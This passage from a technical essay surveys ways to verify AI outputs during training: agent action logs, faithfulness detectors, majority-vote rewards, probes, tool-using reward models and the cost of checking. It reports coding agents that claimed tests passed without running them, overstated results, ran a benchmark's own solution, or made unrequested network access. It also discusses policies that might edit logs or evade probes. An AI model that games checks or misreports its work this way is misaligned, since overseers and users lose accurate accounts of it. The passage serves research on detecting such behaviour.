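Tests also leave some behaviour unexamined. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and correctness barely improved. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined 88 combinations of task and model in which every run passed its tests. It flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task, mostly unrequested network access, and 15 for reaching a result without the specialist knowledge the task was supposed to require. In two tasks, the agent ran the benchmark's own scripted solution instead of computing the result. The outputs were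 correct, so only a record of the agent's actions could reveal this.

### Logs of what an agent did

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the agents' work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

Some of these claims are easy to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" without running any. In its twelve logged actions, it only read files and searched the text of the tests. A simple program could catch this by looking for a successful test run after the agent's last edit.

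Checking only whether the reported actions took place would miss most unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Only 13 misreported which actions took place, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the healthy service was still running the old version. The agents had run the tests and the health check, so a reward that checked only for those would have accepted both reports. The checker has to compare the record with what the user asked for.

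Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the record and a guide to common kinds of unfaithful claim. They tested it on 2,356 claims against a baseline, which was the same model with only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

| Detector | Flagged claims that were unfaithful, % | Unfaithful claims caught, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a short request | 78.8 | 59.7 |
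| FaithDetector | 90.9 | 87.0 |

These percentages imply that about 20.5% of the claims were unfaithful and that FaithDetector misjudged about 4.5% of all claims. Accepting every claim would give an error rate 16 percentage points higher than using the detector. At 10 cents per claim, the detector would be worth using if an error cost more than about 63 cents, which seems likely for work reports. In the cases that users challenged, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time.

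The human annotators used the same records as the detector, so the test measures how well the detector interprets a record but not whether the record is complete. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records of agent runs and found 33 that could mislead a reader. Some attributed the software's messages to the model, and others left out things the model had written or tried to do. All but two of the 33 came from the same agent program, so a developer could fix many of these errors by correcting or replacing one tool.

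A policy that can edit its own log could learn to raise its score by doing so. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that records each command before it runs, in a folder that the agent can read but not change. Comparing this record with the agent's account can reveal, for example, that the agent reported searching the Montreal region but actually searched Ashburn. The comparison can't confirm the agent's stated reasons for acting.

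### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can check answers without an outside source by asking the policy the same question many times, treating the most common answer as correct, and rewarding each answer that matches it. This works if the policy is usually right.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the policy gives the right answer with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, the majority of three answers is right 65% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that training on the majority answer changes $p$ at the rate

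$$\dot{p} = \eta\, p(1-p)\, G_K(p),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, $K$ is the number of answers sampled, and $G_K(p)$ has the same sign as $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. For three answers, $G_3(p) = \sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is about 0.07 at $p = 0.6$ and −0.07 at $p = 0.4$. A policy that starts above one half becomes more accurate, and one that starts below it becomes more consistently wrong.

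Experiments show the same lock-in. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) sampled 1,024 answers at a time and found that the majority answer never changed during 200 rounds of training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, and that in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. One cause is that a habit shared by answers to many problems, such as a preferred number, earns reward on all of them at once.

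*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of replacing verification with majority votes. It argues that if the errors in a batch of questions are unrelated, their effects on the policy may largely cancel out, even when many votes are wrong. But a developer without the right answers can't easily tell whether the errors are related.

Agreement between sampled answers is a better sign of the policy's confidence than of its accuracy. If the policy invents the name of the Tarn Bridge foreman, ten answers may contain ten different names, and a reward based on agreement could teach the policy to leave the name out. But if the bridge opened in 1931 and the policy learned from a popular website that it opened in 1934, all ten answers may give the wrong year.

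### Readings of the policy's internal state

A developer can also use a model's internal state to estimate how confident it is, without sampling many answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates to train Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracted claims from the model's long answers and checked them by web search. Its verdicts served as labels for training probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. One probe found the claims in an answer, and another estimated the probability that each was false. When that probability was high, the policy had to keep, retract or correct the claim. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores became part of the reward.

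The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those points, 10 came from the policy writing more accurate answers by itself, 35 came from inserting corrections as the policy wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained policy made almost the same number of claims as before, about 63 per answer, so the 10-point gain did not come from saying less. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the test, so the test may have missed some errors in its labels.

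Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini search during training would have cost $344,064. But the probes were less reliable than search. When the policy inserted corrections as it wrote, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

A policy could learn to change its internal state so that false claims no longer trigger the probe. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but it might with longer training.

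Agreement and internal readings both reflect what a model has stored and how strongly. A probe trained on search results can learn which internal patterns tend to accompany errors, including low confidence about obscure subjects. But the probe can't look up the Tarn Bridge when it scores a new claim. If the model has firmly stored the wrong year, 1934, its internal state may look the same as it does for a true fact.

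Sometimes a check needs to establish what the model believes. After RLHF, the chatbot in the product experiments often claimed that a product had a feature when its internal probabilities suggested otherwise. A search can show that such a claim is false, but reading the chatbot's internals can help show whether it is contradicting its own information.

### Judges that choose their tools

Most training sets mix factual questions with code, mathematics and ordinary conversation, so running every tool on every answer would waste money. Researchers at Cambridge and Apple built a judge that first decides which tools suit an answer. It can search the web to check claims, run code or check calculations. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary LLM judge.

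To test it on long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini write pairs of answers to 100 questions, then inserted one to three errors into one answer in each pair. They compared a simple prompt that only asks for the better answer with a fuller one that asks the judge to write its own answer first. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4o picked the correct answer. RewardMATH is a set of 483 mathematics problems.

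| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | Fuller | 78 | 80 |
| RewardMATH | Simple | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH | Fuller | 88 | 93 |

With the simple prompt, tools raised the score on factual answers by 18 points. The fuller prompt raised it by 15 points without search, and adding search then gained only 2 more. About 15 of the simple judge's 37 errors in 100 pairs therefore came from not using information already in the model. A developer should improve the prompt before measuring $e_0$. Otherwise, the measured benefit of search will include errors that a few more instructions could have removed.

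Tools did not always help. On 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had failed, the judge with the fuller prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps did not notably improve its performance on any of four datasets.

The judge also sometimes chose the wrong tool. It used the tools on about a quarter of conversations and safety questions, which they were not designed for, and its accuracy there fell by up to about 2 points. In some of these cases, it checked the facts in two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate answer over the refusal, though accuracy should not have decided the choice.

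### Reward models that use tools

Developers can also train a reward model to use tools. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called Themis. Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls the tool, explains what the result means and then gives a score. Its seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search.

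Themis, trained on all the tasks together, ranked the right answer higher 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Themis scored 99% on code, where the ordinary model scored 88%, and 91% on translation, where the ordinary model scored 34%. On questions that needed a Google search, Themis did worse, at 65% compared with 72%. The large gains were on tasks where a tool returns a definite result, whereas a search returns pages that the model still has to interpret.

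The gains may not carry over to other data. When the Cambridge and Apple researchers ran Themis on their own datasets, it did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that their set-up may have contained mistakes. Themis's code tool also needs ready-made tests, which most comparison data lacks.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to compare long answers by searching Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. The table gives its accuracy on new questions of the same kinds.

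| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58 | 63 |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on Hu and colleagues' data | 68 | 91 |

The bottom row nearly isolates the value of search, since both models had 7 billion parameters and trained on the same 27,000 pairs. But the model without search had also been trained earlier as a judge.

However, nobody checked the facts in those pairs. A language model wrote the preferred answer with a reference document and the rejected answer without one, so the rejected answer may contain no errors, and the reward model may have learned to recognize which answer resembles a retrieved document. Hu and colleagues also used the reward model to select training pairs for two small policies, whose average accuracy on three question sets rose by 1.5 and 2.1 points. The gains were 0.4 and 1.2 points when the pairs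 were selected by a different reward model, which could not search and had not trained on the 27,000 pairs. On the data from which the policies' training pairs were selected, the first reward model picked the better answer 75% of the time and the second 69%, so a 6-point advantage in judging led to an advantage of about 1 point in policy accuracy.

Training also has to teach the reward model when to search. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the model stopped searching and guessed. Rewarding suitable tool calls even if the verdict was wrong made it search far too much. They solved this by adding a bonus for suitable tool calls only when the verdict was also correct.

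### The cost of a training run

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* measured the cost of three factual rewards: VeriScore, FActScore (which checks the claims in an answer against an encyclopedia), and the paper's own reward, which uses no search during training. The costs are per answer, not per claim, and are averaged over 50 answers.

We can scale them up using the paper's main training set-up, which has 13,230 questions. The policy answers each question eight times in each of two passes through the set, for a total of 211,680 answers.

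| Reward | Searches per answer | Input tokens per answer | Searches per run | Input tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 56,000 | 11.0 million | 12 billion |
| VeriScore | 33 | 336,000 | 6.9 million | 71 billion |
| Search-free reward | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.3 billion |

If a search costs half a cent, the searches for one run cost about $55,000 with FActScore and $35,000 with VeriScore. But VeriScore's language model processes six times as much text. If processing costs more than about 34 cents per million tokens, VeriScore costs more overall.

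Checking also takes time. Scoring each training step took 1,056 seconds with FActScore and 127 seconds with the search-free reward. Over a full run of 413 steps, that is 121 hours and 15 hours, during which expensive processors may sit idle.

Whether $35,000 is worth paying depends on how much the training helps and how many people use the policy. Suppose the policy makes 10 million claims to users. The two tests of the binary reward give very different estimates of its benefit. If the share of unsupported claims falls by 2.4 points, as Luo and colleagues found, the searches prevent 240,000 such claims at about 14 cents each. If it falls by 24.4 points, as Chen and colleagues found for long answers, they prevent 2.4 million at about 1.4 cents each. The cost per prevented claim also falls as the number of users grows, because the developer pays for the training only once.

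### Saving and reusing results

The search-free reward still depends on searches, but the developer runs them before training starts. The researchers had the base model answer each question eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept a list of about 11 important supported facts for each question. They also trained the small claim-scoring model described earlier. This took about 20 hours, and later runs can reuse the results.

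The small model was right about 82% to 83% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%. The base models reached 78% to 82% after seeing a few examples, so training on checked claims added little. Even so, the complete reward raised the share of supported claims in a 14-billion-parameter model's biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%, while a reward based on FActScore raised it to 54.8%. When both rewards were applied to a version of the model with more training, the FActScore reward did slightly better, at 57.6% against 55.7%.

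A simpler way to save searches is to use a cache, which stores each verdict and reuses it when the same claim appears again. Eight answers about the Tarn Bridge will probably repeat many claims. If each answer makes 33 claims and 60% of all the claims repeat an earlier one, the checker needs about 106 searches instead of 264. A cache helps least with newly made-up claims, which seldom match a stored one. Stored verdicts also need an expiry date, particularly for claims about who holds an office or whether a software package is safe.

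### Checking only some claims

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, 6 of them false, and the checker checks 5 at random. On average, the share of false claims in the sample equals the share in the whole answer, so sampling makes a reward for precision noisier but doesn't bias it. Sampling has a larger effect on a reward that gives nothing to any answer with an error, because the sample misses all 6 false claims 30% of the time and the answer then gets the full reward. If only one of the 30 claims is false, the sample misses it 83% of the time.

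A developer can also check only some answers and increase the penalty to compensate. If the checker examines one answer in ten, multiplying the penalty by ten keeps the average penalty the same. The policy must not be able to predict which answers the checker will examine. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, so the developer should check either all of them or none. Otherwise, an unchecked false answer could score higher than an answer in which the checker found a less serious error.

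Random checks spend most of their money on claims that are easy to judge. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive check only when the probe's confidence is low. If a cheap scorer gives the probability $p$ that a claim is false, and a lookup would settle the matter, the lookup pays when

$$\min(p,\, 1-p)\,L > c.$$

If each error costs 10 cents and each lookup costs 1 cent, the developer should look up only claims for which $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If those made up a tenth of the claims in the Gemma experiment, the bill would be about $38,000 instead of $344,000.

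This relies on the scorer's probabilities staying accurate as the policy changes, but in the local history example they become inaccurate. A developer should therefore also look up a small random sample of the claims the scorer rates as safe.

### When to check

The same search has different effects at different stages. The table uses VeriScore's 33 searches per answer and assumes 27,000 labelled pairs, the training run described above and a final test of 2,000 answers.

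| Stage | Searches | What the results can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 1.8 million, once | Train the reward model to prefer accurate answers |
| Scoring | 6.9 million per run | Reward or penalize each new answer on its facts |
| Before release | 65,000 per policy | Measure the errors that remain |

Labelling is the best stage to check for errors that follow a pattern, such as fake statistics with suspiciously exact decimals, but not for errors in isolated facts, such as the year a bridge opened.

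Checks at scoring time are worth the extra resources when each answer depends on a new fact or when the policy is likely to exploit a clue. They are also the natural choice for code and logs, because the software that runs the agent already produces the evidence.

Almost any developer can afford a check before release. If 10% of the 2,000 answers contain a serious error, the estimated error rate will usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true rate. The test should use different sources and a different checker from those used in training, since the policy may have learned the training checker's mistakes. The developer can stop a release if the result is poor, but still has to find out which part of the training caused the errors.

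### Matching checks to harms

A web search is often not the cheapest adequate check. The figures in the last column come from the worked examples and studies above and would differ for another policy or checker.

| Harm | Deciding fact | Cheapest adequate check | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | The words and the conversation | Text-only reward model | Dialect bias and disputed standards |
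| Summary that contradicts a pasted article | The article | Text-only reward model trained to compare the two | Contradictions that it misses |
| False claim about a public event | What happened | Search, mainly for uncertain claims | 6.5 in 100 in the local history example |
| Invented reference or software package | Whether it exists | One query to a catalogue or registry | Gaps in the catalogue, and real papers that don't support the claim |
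| Copied passage | Earlier texts and permission to use them | Text index, then a check of the licence | Paraphrases, texts missing from the index and unclear fair use |
| Faulty program | How the program behaves | Running it on varied tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| False report of an agent's work | What the agent did and delivered | Protected log, compared with the request | About 4.5% of claims with FaithDetector, plus gaps in the log |
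| Intimate claim about a private person | Mainly consent | Text-only penalty, with no search | 2.5% in the bus driver example, all of them acceptable disclosures |
| Accusation against an official | Whether the conduct took place | Search of court records and news, matched to the right person | Shared names and unproven accusations |
| Unequal treatment of groups | What the policy tells other users | Paired prompts | Small differences, and groups that nobody tested |
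| Claim that the policy itself doubts | The policy's internal state | Probe | 44% of hallucinations missed in the Gemma experiment, including any that the model firmly believed |
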